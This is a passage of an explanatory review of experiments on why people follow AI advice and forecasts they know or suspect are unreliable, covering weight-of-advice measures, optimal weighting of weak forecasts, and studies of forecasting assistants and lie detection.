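# Why people rely on AI predictions they know are unreliable

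## How experiments measure reliance on a prediction

Psychologists and researchers in human-computer interaction study whether people adopt an AI system's forecast or answer, blend it with their own view, or set it aside. One puzzle is that people often follow the system even when they have been warned about it, have seen it fail, or don't know how often it is right. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which a person makes a judgment, sees advice, and may then revise the judgment.

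In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), students answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, then discussed five of them by text chat with an adviser. The instructions warned that the adviser "may not always be correct". The adviser was GPT-4.5, a language model made by OpenAI. For one group of 37 students, the researchers had told it to argue for the wrong answer in each of the first four conversations. Students saw the correct answer after every conversation, so by the fifth question this group had seen the adviser get all four wrong. The adviser then disagreed with them again, and 61% of the group adopted its answer.

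Participants had noticed the errors. On seven-point scales, they rated how often the AI made incorrect statements at 5.6 and their willingness to follow it in a real situation at 2.5. Whether 61% is a lot depends on how one measures reliance.

### The advice-taking experiment

The basic design predates AI chat. Psychologists call it the judge-advisor system (the "judge" is the person who decides), and it goes back to work by Sniezek and Buckley in the mid-1990s. Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, used a simple version. Thirty undergraduates estimated the dates of fifteen historical events, such as the opening of the Suez Canal. They learned that there would be a second round only after finishing all fifteen. In that round, the computer showed each student their first estimate for each question beside another person's estimate, drawn at random from a pool of fifty, and the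 student typed a final estimate. Students never saw the correct answers. They earned a bonus of one shekel, about 30 cents at the time, for each final estimate with a smaller than average error.

The first judgment provides a baseline. Without it, researchers couldn't distinguish people who already agreed with the advice from people who changed their minds because of it. The bonus gives people a reason to be accurate, since anyone who moves toward bad advice out of politeness earns a little less.

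Researchers have since replaced the human adviser with algorithms and chatbots. *Advice from artificial intelligence* (2024), a review of 120 articles, takes its categories from the research on human advisers. It covers systems that advise a person who makes the decision, but not systems that act on their own, which raise different problems.

### Weight of advice

When the answers are numbers, the usual measure is the weight of advice:

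weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

In Yaniv's sample question, a person first dates the opening of the Suez Canal to 1905, and the adviser says 1830. If the person then settles on 1885, they have moved 20 of the 75 years between the two dates, so the weight is 20/75, or about 0.27. Staying at 1905 would give 0, and adopting 1830 would give 1.

The formula is unreliable when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the adviser had said 1904 and the person had then changed their estimate to 1900, the weight would be a meaningless 5. If the adviser had said 1905, the same as the first estimate, the formula would divide by zero. Estimates that overshoot the advice or move away from it also give values outside the range from 0 to 1, but these are uncommon. In over 95% of Yaniv's cases, the final estimate fell between the first estimate and the advice.

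Weight of advice measures only changes in a person's best guess, so it misses changes in confidence. A person who hears their own guess repeated back may become much surer of it, and might stake more money on it, without changing it. *The Bad Thing About Good Advice*, a paper on advice and overconfidence, separates changes in a person's best guess from changes in the probabilities they assign to all the possible answers.

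A mean weight of 0.3 could come from everyone moving 30% of the way toward the advice, or from three people in ten adopting it fully while the other seven ignore it. Real data look like a mixture of the two. Of Yaniv's 450 individual trials, 58% had weights of up to 0.3, 20% had weights around the middle, and 22% had weights of 0.7 or more. Himmelstein (2022) found that weights cluster into three groups, which correspond to declining the advice, compromising with it and adopting it. In *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, a meta-analysis of more than 100,000 observations from 49 studies, Helmer, Ventura and colleagues report that compromise is the most common response and full adoption is fairly rare, but that in some studies people decline more often than they compromise. The distinction matters when predictions are bad, because moving partway toward a wrong forecast usually adds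 less error than adopting it fully.

The weight people give to advice also varies with how far the advice is from their first estimate. Among the more knowledgeable half of participants in Yaniv's second study, the weight fell from 0.33 for near advice to 0.17 for far advice. The less knowledgeable half showed no clear decline. Two experiments can therefore report different weights for equally good advisers because the advice in one was farther from people's first estimates.

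### Switching rate

Many questions have no intermediate answers, such as whether a defendant will reoffend or whether A or B is correct. For these choice tasks, researchers measure the switching rate, which is how often people who initially disagreed with the advice end up adopting it. They exclude cases where the person and the advice agreed from the start, because the person can't switch to an answer they already gave.

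A switching rate is hard to interpret without a baseline, because an unsure person who is asked the same either-or question twice will sometimes change their answer by chance. Jones and colleagues estimate the probability of such a change as (1 − c)/2, where c is the person's confidence in the first answer on a scale from 0 to 1. This gives zero for someone who is certain and one half for someone who is purely guessing.

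This changes the look of the 61%. For the fifth conversation the researchers had deliberately chosen a question on which each student felt unsure. Average confidence was 21%, which puts the chance baseline at about 40%, so only some 21 percentage points of the 61 are left for the adviser to explain. In their third experiment they did the opposite and chose the question that each student had answered most confidently and correctly. Average confidence was now 95% and the baseline about 2.8%. After four wrong answers, again with the correct answer on screen each time, 21% of students switched, which is 18 points above chance. The raw rates differ by a factor of three and the excess over chance hardly differs at all. (The comparison is a rough one. The 18 points narrowly missed statistical significance, at p = 0.067.)

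The baseline formula reasonably assumes that people report their confidence accurately and that an unsure person's second answer is more or less a coin toss. A comparison group that gets no prediction provides a more direct check. Naito and Shirado (2026), in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, included such a group in a small money game. Participants could take both of two boxes or only the second. The first held a dollar. They learned that an AI system had already predicted their choice, and that the second box held three dollars if the system had predicted they would leave the dollar and nothing otherwise. Their choice could no longer change the contents, yet 41 of 100 left the dollar. When a random wheel had filled the box instead, 26 of 100 left it. The AI label accounts for the 15-point difference, and reporting the 41% alone would have made the effect look nearly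 three times as large.

### How far people move toward human advice

The best-established finding from decades of this work is that people give human advice too little weight, which psychologists call egocentric discounting. In Yaniv's first study, the mean weight was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 participants averaged below 0.5. He reports that people shifted 20 to 30% toward the advice in Harvey and Fischer's *Taking advice* (1997). He also notes that people given a statistical forecast in a 1995 study by Lim and O'Connor weighted their own forecast about twice as heavily, which gives the statistical forecast a weight of roughly a third. In later experiments, the average weight was between 0.3 and 0.4.

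This makes people less accurate. Yaniv's students and their advisers came from the same population and were about equally good at estimating dates. Yaniv used the correct answers to calculate that the best average weight would have been 0.44.

His explanation is that people can examine their own reasons but not the adviser's. They remember why they answered 1905, but they get the adviser's answer of 1830 without any reasons. This fits the finding that people who knew less, and so presumably had fewer reasons to remember, gave the advice more weight (0.33 versus 0.20). It also raises the question of whether people give more weight to advice from AI assistants, which usually explain their reasons at length.

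People rarely ignore advice completely. Harvey and Fischer found that even experienced judges took some advice from novices, and suggested that people are reluctant to reject help outright. So giving some weight to a source one knows to be worse than oneself is not unique to AI. People do respond to an adviser's record, especially to the bad parts of it. Yaniv and Kleinberger (2000), in *Advice Taking in Decision Making*, concluded that a good reputation may be easier to lose than to gain.

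The "third of the way" and the 61% measure different things, so comparing them doesn't show that people resist advice from other people more than advice from machines. In a choice task, a person can only switch or stay, and someone who is nearly undecided will switch after a small change in confidence. In the first experiment by Jones and colleagues, 79% of students across all groups switched on the final question, while their confidence moved toward the adviser's answer by an average of 33 points out of a possible 100. Finding out whether people treat AI advice differently requires experiments that compare human and AI advisers on the same task.

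### Reliance, trust and overreliance

Reliance is what people do with advice, while trust is what they say or feel about its source. Research on advice usually treats trust as a belief in the source's ability, good will and integrity. Reliance and trust often go together, but not always. *Is That Clear?* (2026), a study of how language models ask clarifying questions, cites earlier work in which features of the task changed people's reliance without a matching change in reported trust. The difference is plainer among the students with the bad adviser. On the fifth question, 61% of them took its answer, but in a survey straight afterwards the group rated its willingness to follow such an adviser at only 2.5 out of 7. A questionnaire about trust in AI is therefore weak evidence of what the same people will do with a prediction.

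Overreliance means following advice more than its accuracy, compared with one's own, justifies, so researchers can't establish it without knowing how accurate both the adviser and the person are. In the Suez Canal example, the person's first guess was 1905, 36 years after the canal opened in 1869. Moving to 1885 cut the error to 16 years, and giving the advice a weight of 0.48 would have removed it. Adopting the adviser's answer of 1830 would have left an error of 39 years, slightly worse than ignoring the adviser. The person could not have known this in advance, so a single question cannot show whether they relied on the adviser too much or too little, and researchers have to average over many. On average, Yaniv's students gave advice some weight, but less than its accuracy justified.

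Judging by the evidence they had, the students with the bad adviser relied on it too much. They had seen it get all four earlier questions wrong, which was a good reason to pick the opposite of its answer on a two-option question. Switching to its answer on the fifth question did them little harm on average, but they could not have known that Jones and colleagues had arranged for the adviser to be right about half the time on that question, about as often as the students' own first answers.

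Three older terms overlap with overreliance. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion and overlook evidence against it; much of the early research concerned pilots and cockpit systems. Algorithm aversion means giving advice less weight because it comes from a machine rather than a person, and algorithm appreciation means giving it more. Neither term depends on how much weight the advice deserves, so a person can show algorithm aversion and overreliance at once. For example, a person might give a forecast a weight of 0.4 when it comes from a computer and 0.5 when it comes from a human expert, even though it merits only 0.1.

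### What "known to be unreliable" can mean

People can "know" that a prediction is unreliable in four quite different ways, and experiments on one are poor evidence about the others.

The clearest approach is accuracy disclosure. Before people make a decision, the experimenter tells them how often the system has been right, so they can estimate how much weight its advice deserves. In earlier experiments that Jones and colleagues review, people relied more on a system when its stated accuracy was higher.

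People may instead observe the errors. This requires outcome feedback, in which they see the correct answer after each decision. Without it, they may see a system's wrong answers but not recognise them as wrong. When Jones and colleagues repeated their experiment without showing the correct answers, students mostly had no way to recognise the adviser's errors. An adviser that had been wrong in all four earlier conversations persuaded 89% of students on the fifth question, compared with 90% for an adviser that had been right in all four.

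A general warning is even weaker. Students in both experiments had read a warning that the adviser might not always be correct, similar to the notice many chatbots show at the bottom of the screen. The warning gives no error rate, so even a reader who takes it seriously cannot tell how much to discount an answer.

Finally, participants may not know how accurate the predictions are. Naito and Shirado withheld this information on purpose. When asked, participants in their second study estimated the AI's accuracy at about 62% on average, although no algorithm was predicting anything.

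Many of the best-known results come from experiments in which people don't know how accurate the system is. Jones and colleagues point out that in most experiments on persuasion by language models, people encounter the system for the first time and have no track record to judge it by. Such experiments can show that people defer to AI by default, but not that they disregard evidence against it, because the participants had no such evidence. The difference matters a great deal in practice, because telling people the accuracy may be enough if they don't know it, but more such information may not help someone who has just seen the system give four wrong answers.

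There are four main possible explanations for why people go along with a doubtful prediction, and more than one may be true. First, using it may be sensible, because even a mediocre second opinion can reduce error, as it did for Yaniv's students, whose average error fell from 56 years to 45. Second, people may expect too much of AI and overestimate its accuracy when nobody tells them the real figure. Third, they may have doubts but fail to act on them. Fourth, they may grant AI what Naito and Shirado call predictive authority, which means treating it as able to predict outcomes, including their own choices, whatever its record.

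## The case that using a weak prediction is reasonable

A forecast that is less accurate than a person's own guess can still improve that guess. The two seldom make the same mistake, so combining them tends to cancel part of the error. A poor forecast deserves less weight than a good one, but it usually deserves some, and for numerical estimates one can calculate how much. Much of what looks like gullibility in the experiments may therefore be ordinary use of a second opinion.

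### How much weight a worse forecast deserves

Suppose a person and an AI system both estimate the same number, and neither runs high or low on average (statisticians call such estimates unbiased). Write σ₁ for the person's typical error and σ₂ for the AI's, where "typical" means the square root of the average squared error. The person then gives the AI's estimate a weight of w and their own the remaining 1 − w. If the two errors are independent, so that knowing one is no help in guessing the other, the average squared error of the final estimate is

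(1 − w)²σ₁² + w²σ₂²

As w rises from 0, the first term shrinks and the second grows, but the second grows very slowly at first. At a weight of 0.01, the AI contributes only a ten-thousandth of its squared error. Setting the derivative to zero gives the weight with the smallest total:

best weight = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂²)

The best weight to give an AI's prediction is above zero however bad the AI is. If a person's typical error is 10 and the AI's is 20, the best weight on the AI is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2. This cuts the person's squared error by a fifth, from 100 to 80 (64 + 16). At a weight of 0.4, the squared error is back to 100 (36 + 64), and at 0.5 it is 125, which is worse than ignoring the AI. In general, any weight below twice the best one reduces the error, and any weight above that increases it.

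People typically move about 30% of the way toward human advice, which is the best weight for an independent adviser whose typical error is about 1.5 times their own. Moving that far does no harm on average until the adviser's error reaches about 2.4 times their own. Someone who moved 30% toward an adviser they knew nothing about would therefore usually gain, unless the adviser was very inaccurate.

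Real systems can also predict consistently too high or too low. A bias of b adds b² to the AI's squared error in the formula, so if the AI in the example also predicted 20 too high on average, its best weight would fall from 0.2 to about 0.11. A person who knows the bias can subtract it and keep the weight at 0.2.

### When both sources make the same mistake

Independence does a lot of the work here. If the two errors have a correlation of ρ, the best weight becomes

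best weight = (σ₁² − ρσ₁σ₂) / (σ₁² + σ₂² − 2ρσ₁σ₂)

In the example, a correlation of 0.5 makes the top line 100 − 100 = 0, so the AI deserves no weight at all.

| Weight on the AI | Squared error if errors are independent | Squared error if the correlation is 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 112 |
| 0.4 | 100 | 148 |
| 0.5 | 125 | 175 |
| 1 | 400 | 400 |

When the correlation ρ between the person's errors and the AI's equals σ₁/σ₂, the ratio of their standard deviations, the AI's estimate is statistically the same as the person's own estimate with extra noise, so it adds no information. Above that correlation, the best weight on the AI's estimate is negative, which means moving away from its answer. If the two are equally accurate, the best weight is 0.5 at any correlation below 1, and a higher correlation only reduces the benefit of combining them.

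A person who has read the same news stories that a language model draws on will share some of its errors. Asking a second model may not help much either, because the leading models' forecasts can be highly correlated, according to evidence cited in *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining language models' forecasts. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point in a general model of AI advice, where the benefit depends on how much the AI adds to what the person already knows, which accuracy figures alone don't measure.

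### Choosing between two answers

A little information is often worth nothing to someone who must choose between A and B, because they can't shift their answer slightly toward B. A weak signal won't change their choice unless they are already torn between the two. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?*, an economics paper, describes the general result, which goes back to Radner and Stiglitz in 1984.

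Suppose the person is right with probability p, the adviser is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree on a two-option question, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the adviser is

q(1 − p) / [q(1 − p) + p(1 − q)]

This is above one half only when q is greater than p, so the person should switch only if the adviser is more accurate than they are.

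However, the comparison has to be made question by question, because many advisers that are less accurate than a person overall are still more accurate on the questions that person finds hard. For example, a person might be 90% likely to be right on half the questions and 55% likely on the other half, which makes 72.5% overall. An AI that is right 60% of the time on both kinds is worse overall, but if the person uses its answers only on the hard questions, their accuracy rises to 75%. If they followed it on every question, their accuracy would fall to 60%.

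An adviser who is always wrong on two-option questions is useful, because one can do the opposite and always be right. An adviser who is right half the time is useless. With four options, doing the opposite helps much less, since a wrong answer rules out only one of them. This approach also requires knowing that the adviser is always wrong, and a short run of errors is weaker evidence of that than it feels. An adviser who is right half the time will get four in a row wrong one time in sixteen. If someone's general experience of AI is worth ten earlier answers, eight of them right, then four new errors make the record eight out of fourteen, or 57%. On a two-option question where they would otherwise be guessing, it would still be sensible to follow the AI's prediction.

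### People who used a weak classifier well

In one experiment, people behaved much as they should by this reasoning. For *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task* (2022), Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers asked 132 online participants to sort 256 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories such as bear, bottle and truck. For 192 of the images, participants saw an AI classifier's suggestions, shaded darker green where the classifier was more confident. They sorted the other 64 without help. The researchers trained three versions of the classifier, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate, and assigned each participant to one. After every image, participants saw the correct answer.

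Accuracy improved with all three classifiers, including the one that was less accurate than the participants themselves. The researchers calculated an upper bound on how well people could have done by counting an image as correct if either the unaided human or the classifier had got it right. Participants came close to this bound, although reaching it would require knowing which answer to accept on every image. (The bound is easy to approach on the clearest images, where both are usually right.) On images where participants had low confidence, they were far more accurate than they would have been by always accepting the classifier's answer, so they weren't just copying it when unsure.

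Tejeda Lemus and colleagues give three reasons why it went so well: people are experts at recognising everyday objects and know when they are struggling; rating their confidence made them stop and think; and the feedback taught them what the classifier was good at. These conditions are usually much weaker in forecasting. The outcome may be months away, and few people can judge well how far off their guess about next month's exchange rate is likely to be. The researchers say that the low stakes and immediate feedback limit what can be concluded from their study.

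### A forecasting assistant with deliberate flaws

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested AI help with real forecasts, and gave some people an assistant they had set up to forecast badly. In November 2023, participants forecast six numbers for the end of December, including the dollar's price in roubles, the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea and the number of commercial flights in operation. They could win a $100 prize for accuracy. The analysis covers 991 people in three groups.

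One group could chat with GPT-4-Turbo, then a leading OpenAI model, which was told to reason like a superforecaster (a person with an outstanding record in forecasting tournaments). Another group had the same model, but it was told to be overconfident and to ignore base rates (how often such things usually happen). The control group had an older, weaker model that was told not to give forecasts.

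When the researchers asked the flawed assistant the six questions directly, its answers were all too high, by 13% to 471%. The superforecasting version was more accurate on all six. Yet people with the flawed assistant had 28% less error than the control group, and people with the superforecasting one had 24% less. The difference was not statistically significant.

A question about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, contributed a lot to that tie. Many people seem to have confused the hash rate with Bitcoin's price, and the flawed assistant's users were more accurate on this question because they gave much higher numbers. Without it, the good assistant cut error by 41% and the flawed one by 29%. The researchers hadn't planned this analysis, but excluding the question seems sensible, and the flawed assistant's users were still much more accurate than the control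 group.

The question about flights suggests that a bad forecast can help people who would otherwise be guessing. The flawed assistant's direct forecast was 46% too high, but its users had an average error score of 0.03, against 0.39 in the control group. Most people have very little idea how many commercial flights operate in a day, so σ₁ in the formula was enormous, and a number that was 46% too high was better than a wild guess. The benefit shrank or disappeared where people knew more or the assistant was further off. On migrant arrivals, where the assistant's forecast was 471% too high, its users did about as well as the control group (0.68 against 0.71), and on the rouble they did slightly worse (0.78 against 0.67).

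This is good evidence that a weak forecast can help, but weaker evidence about forecasts people know are unreliable. The researchers introduced the flawed system simply as an assistant, so its users had no particular reason to distrust it. The control group also had a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether bad advice is better than no AI at all. Schoenegger and colleagues also suspect that some of the benefit came from discussing the questions in numbers, whatever the numbers were.

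An assistant that improves individual forecasts may still make pooled forecasts worse, because people who consult the same assistant make correlated errors, which cancel less when their forecasts are combined. Excluding the Bitcoin question, the median forecast of the flawed assistant's users had an average error score of 0.28, against 0.15 for the control group, even though the typical user was more accurate than the typical control participant. With that question included, the users' median forecast had the lower error, and the researchers draw no firm conclusion.

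### How accurate AI forecasts are in 2026

For most people in 2026, a forecast from one of the best AI systems is not a weak prediction. The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench scores AI and human forecasts of future events. Its Brier scores average the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower is better, and answering 50% every time gives 0.25. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters. The general public's median forecast had fallen from second place a year earlier to 22nd.

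The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that by July 2026, systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind were statistically level with superforecasters. The comparison depends on extrapolation because the human forecasts date from 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects to it for that reason. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, but the institute lists the same caveat.

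Contests between people and bots on the same live questions avoid that problem. They also prevent information about the outcome from leaking into the forecast, as it can in tests on past events. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of comparisons between people and AI, cites this leakage as its reason for doubting several papers that report AI beating superforecasters. The forecasting platform Metaculus pits ten professional forecasters against a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals won by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within chance, after winning by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August a bot was leading the Metaculus Cup, a tournament for both people and bots, and that AI held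 five of the top ten places. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company and had doubted a year earlier that AI could compete with the best people.

Under these conditions, the AI's forecast now gets more weight than the person's in the worked example. If the person's typical error is 20 and the AI's is 10, the best weight on the AI is 0.8 when their errors are independent. When the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight is 1, so the person should adopt the AI's forecast.

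These results come from particular systems, though, most of which search for news and combine several models. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) examined ForecastBench's prediction-market questions, where forecasters can see a recent market price. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than that price, and none clearly beat it after a correction for the number of tests. On an index where answering 50% every time scores 50, the benchmark's own plain models scored 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it. Copying the price would have scored 70.9. So a plain chatbot may be a far weaker forecaster than the headlines suggest, and someone who has already seen the market price may learn little from even a good system.

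### Whether people set the weight sensibly

If people used weak predictions reasonably, they would give more weight to better ones and less to those that repeat what they already know. On average, they seem to give other sources too little weight. In *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon et al., 2026), participants made guesses based on balls that they and a partner had drawn from an urn. Participants gave their partner's draws 41% less weight than their own, even when they sat beside the partner and watched, so distrust of the partner's reports can't be the reason. Agarwal and Moehring (2025) found that people also respond too little to confident AI predictions, more because they overrate their own information than because they underrate the AI.

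In a working paper by Agarwal, Moehring, Rajpurkar and Salz, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *Against human-AI collaboration* (2023), radiologists made two errors with opposite effects. They gave the AI's information too little weight relative to their own, but they also failed to account for the overlap between the two, which makes advice look more valuable than it is. A moderate weight can therefore come from two errors that happen to offset each other.

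The most direct test is in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information* (Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong, 2026), which studies cases where an algorithm predicts better than people on average, but people sometimes have information it lacks. For example, a shop manager might know that a festival next weekend will double sales of a product, while the algorithm uses only past sales. The manager should then double the algorithm's prediction. For products they know nothing special about, they should leave the prediction alone.

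In an online experiment, participants predicted demand for 20 products while seeing an algorithm's predictions. They tended to average their own prediction with the algorithm's, using about the same weight whether or not they had valuable private information. The researchers call this naïve advice weighting. It led people to follow the algorithm too closely when they knew something useful and not closely enough when they didn't, and it raised their prediction error by 20% to 61%.

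If a person gives the AI's prediction the same weight on every question, that weight can look sensible to an experimenter who checks only the mean, even though it hurts the person's accuracy on the questions they know well. Suppose the AI's typical error is always 20, while the person's is 10 on half the questions and 40 on the rest, and all the errors are independent. The best weight on the AI's prediction is 0.2 for the first half and 0.8 for the second, which gives an average squared error of 200. The best single weight is 0.68, which gives 272. On the questions the person knows well, using that single weight nearly doubles their squared error, from 100 without the AI to 195.

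One could defend the habit as a rule of thumb that takes little effort. A thesis chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, makes a similar argument about people's general reluctance to take advice: participants would earn more in the laboratory by taking more of it, but outside the laboratory being too trusting can do them serious harm. That may explain why people give advice little weight, but it is a less convincing defence of giving it the same weight every time, because modest help was enough to improve people's predictions. In a second experiment, Balakrishnan and colleagues showed participants which information the algorithm used, without explaining how it used it, and prediction error fell by 25%. In a third, they steered people away from averaging and toward using private information only to decide how far to depart from the algorithm, and error fell by 34%.

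### Which results this view explains

This view explains reliance well when people know little themselves and have no evidence against the AI. It explains the benefit from the weak image classifier, and probably much of the benefit from the flawed forecasting assistant. It also fits the students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues who never saw the correct answers. They were unsure of their own answers and had little reason to doubt a capable language model, so following it was a reasonable bet.

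This argument can even apply to some of the students who saw the adviser give four wrong answers. Their average confidence on the fifth question was equivalent to about a 60% chance of being right, so a student who still gave the adviser a 57% chance would lose little by switching. But those students later reported low willingness to follow such an adviser, which doesn't suggest that they had judged its record good enough. It is even harder to explain why some students switched on their most confident answers. They had been about 97.5% sure on average, and no sensible estimate of an adviser with that record could outweigh that, although the number who switched beyond what chance would produce was small and uncertain.

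The formulas here don't settle whether it was reasonable for people in the money game to give up a dollar because an AI had supposedly predicted their choice. That depends on whether one's own choice counts as evidence about a prediction already made.

In most of the other experiments, whether people relied on the AI reasonably depends on how accurate they thought it was. A weight of 0.4 is too high for someone who believes the AI's typical error is three times their own, and too low for someone who believes the two are equal. If people aren't told the AI's accuracy, they have to estimate it, and if they overestimate it, even a sensible rule for weighting its predictions will lead them to rely on it too much.

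## The case that people expect too much of AI when its accuracy is not shown

One view is that people rely too much on AI because they overestimate its accuracy. On this view, they mistake bad predictions for good ones, and they correct themselves once somebody tells them how accurate the AI actually is.

If that is right, people who don't know a system's accuracy should rely on a bad system about as much as on a good one, because they are making the same guess about both. Learning the accuracy should make them rely less on a system that is worse than they assumed, and change little if it is about as good as they assumed.

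### A lie-detection experiment

Bhattacharya, Dugar and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly*, tested this with transcripts of *To Tell the Truth*, an American television show of the 1950s. In each session, three contestants claimed to be the same person, for example an army captain who climbed mountains. The real person had to answer the judges' questions truthfully, while the two impostors could lie. Someone picking a contestant at random would be right 33% of the time.

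The researchers had GPT-4 read 132 transcripts, and it identified the real person in 74 of them, or 56%. They then created advisers of different accuracy by choosing which transcripts to use. The 20% adviser gave GPT-4's actual answers to five transcripts, one of them correct. The 40% and 60% advisers used other sets of five, with two and three correct answers.

Each of 545 Americans read one of these sets online, picked a contestant for each transcript and rated their confidence. They then learned that an AI had read the same five transcripts, saw its answers beside their own, and chose which of the two to submit. They earned $3 if their final answer on a randomly chosen transcript was correct. About half also read how many of the five the AI had got right. Nobody learned during the task which answers were correct.

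| AI's accuracy | Did people see it? | Correct before advice | Switched to the AI's answer | Correct after advice | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | No | 30.1% | 21.5% | 25.5% | −4.6 |
| 20% | Yes | 25.5% | 13.6% | 25.1% | −0.4 |
| 40% | No | 39.8% | 24.3% | 37.5% | −2.2 |
| 40% | Yes | 41.8% | 17.1% | 44.0% | +2.2 |
| 60% | No | 37.4% | 24.9% | 47.9% | +10.4 |
| 60% | Yes | 36.2% | 22.9% | 46.2% | +10.0 |

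(The switching column is a share of all transcripts, including those on which the person and the AI already agreed, so it understates how often people gave way in a disagreement. If they disagreed on two thirds of the transcripts, as random guessers would, then 21.5% of all transcripts is about a third of the disagreements.)

People who didn't know the AI's accuracy switched about equally often whichever adviser they had, and the small differences are well within chance. Seeing the answers evidently didn't help them tell a bad adviser from a good one. With the 20% adviser, they switched in 98 of 455 decisions and ended up with 21 fewer correct answers than they started with.

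The figures changed what people did, roughly as the theory predicts. Switching fell by 8 points among those who learned that their adviser was right 20% of the time and by 7 points for the 40% adviser. For the 60% adviser, it fell by only 2 points, which could easily be chance. People who saw the 20% figure lost only two correct answers. (The paper describes this as a tiny gain, but the rates it reports imply a tiny loss.)

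The benefit to accuracy is less certain than the change in behaviour. With the 20% adviser, both groups finished at about 25% correct, but the informed group had started lower, before anyone had mentioned an AI, so it had fewer correct answers to lose. It lost 0.4 points, while the other group lost 4.6. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.03), but part of it may come from the unequal start.

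Comparisons between advisers are even weaker, because each adviser was paired with a different set of five transcripts. The transcripts that had fooled GPT-4 were also hard for people, who got only 28% of them right on their own, worse than guessing. This is another case of shared errors, with the AI least useful on the transcripts where people most needed help.

### How much of the reliance expectations explain

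At the end, Bhattacharya and colleagues asked participants how many of the AI's five answers they thought were correct. Among those who hadn't seen the accuracy, the median answer was three for every adviser. The averages were 2.7 for the 20% adviser, 2.8 for the 40% adviser and 2.9 for the 60% adviser.

The researchers explain the results with a simple model in which a person switches if they think the AI is more likely to be right than they are. When the AI's accuracy is hidden, people compare their confidence in their own answer with the accuracy they expect of the AI. When they know the accuracy, they use the real figure. This changes the comparison a lot when they expected 2.7 correct answers and the real figure is 1, but hardly at all when they expected 2.9 and the real figure is 3.

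The numbers fit this explanation fairly well. Among people who hadn't seen the accuracy, each extra correct answer they expected of the AI was associated with 4.35 points more switching, after controlling for their confidence and how hard they found the transcript. At that rate, lowering expectations from 2.7 to 1 should cut switching by about 7 points, and the actual fall was 8. For the 40% adviser, the predicted fall is about 4 points, and the actual fall was 7. The causation might partly run the other way, since people who had often taken the AI's answers might then have credited it with more correct ones. Other participants, who were asked before they saw any of the AI's answers, had a similar average expectation of 3.2.

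However, people's expectations of the AI's accuracy explain only the switching that stopped after disclosure. If someone has no idea who the real contestant is and disagrees with an AI that is right 20% of the time, the remaining 80% is split between the other two contestants. Their own pick therefore has a 40% chance of being right, twice the AI's, and they should keep it unless something about that transcript suggests the AI got it right. Disclosure should have brought switching close to zero, but it reduced switching by only a little over a third. These results don't support Bhattacharya and colleagues' conclusion that the gap between expected and actual accuracy entirely drives the undue reliance on poor advisers.

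It's also debatable whether these participants expected too much of AI. Averaged over the three advisers, they expected 2.8 correct answers out of five, or 56%, which is exactly how often GPT-4 was right across all 132 transcripts. They were wrong about the 20% adviser because the researchers had deliberately picked transcripts on which the model mostly failed. So the experiment shows what happens when an AI does worse on a particular task than it generally does, which surely happens often, but it doesn't show that people overrate AI in general.

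### Expectations about other sources and other tasks

If expectations determine reliance, people should rely most on the advisers they expect to be most accurate. Cillo, Sessa and colleagues (2026), in *The role of expectations and explicit accuracy information*, compared advice from algorithms, human experts and systems that combine the two. Participants expected the combined systems to be the most accurate, but used their advice no more than advice from the other sources. Within each kind of source, however, participants who thought the source was more accurate used its advice more.

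Participants used advice from all the sources more when accuracy was stated, and the more accurate ones most. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people guess optimistically when accuracy is missing, because at least some of the figures should then have disappointed them. People may also give an adviser with no stated record less weight than it deserves, as they usually do with human advisers. Disclosure presumably raises reliance when the true figure is above what people had assumed and lowers it when the figure is below, and the study by Bhattacharya and colleagues included no adviser that clearly beat expectations.

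In *Do People Rely on ChatGPT More Than Their Peers*, Fu and Hanaki (2024) asked students to estimate what share of a news article was written by a person rather than by GPT-2, an early language model. The students then saw an estimate from GPT-4, fellow students or linguistics experts. Their prior beliefs about these sources affected whether they took the advice and how far they moved toward it. Relying on a source improved accuracy mainly when its advice was good.

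These beliefs may change over time. Only the second experiment included advice from linguists. Students relied on the linguists more than students in the same experiment relied on ChatGPT, but less than students in the first experiment had relied on ChatGPT. Fu and Hanaki suggest that opinions of AI detection changed between the two experiments. If so, an experiment's findings about people's default expectations may go out of date quickly, even if its finding about disclosure doesn't.

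People may also guess an AI's accuracy on one task from its performance on another. In *Understanding Choice Independence and Error Types in Human-AI Collaboration* (Erlei, Sharma and Gadiraju, 2024), 611 people played a farmer who must predict how much extra water two fictional crops need. For one crop, the researchers gave participants a rule of thumb that made fairly accurate predictions easy. For the other, participants had to work out their own rule from experience, and their predictions were less accurate. They could delegate either prediction to an AI.

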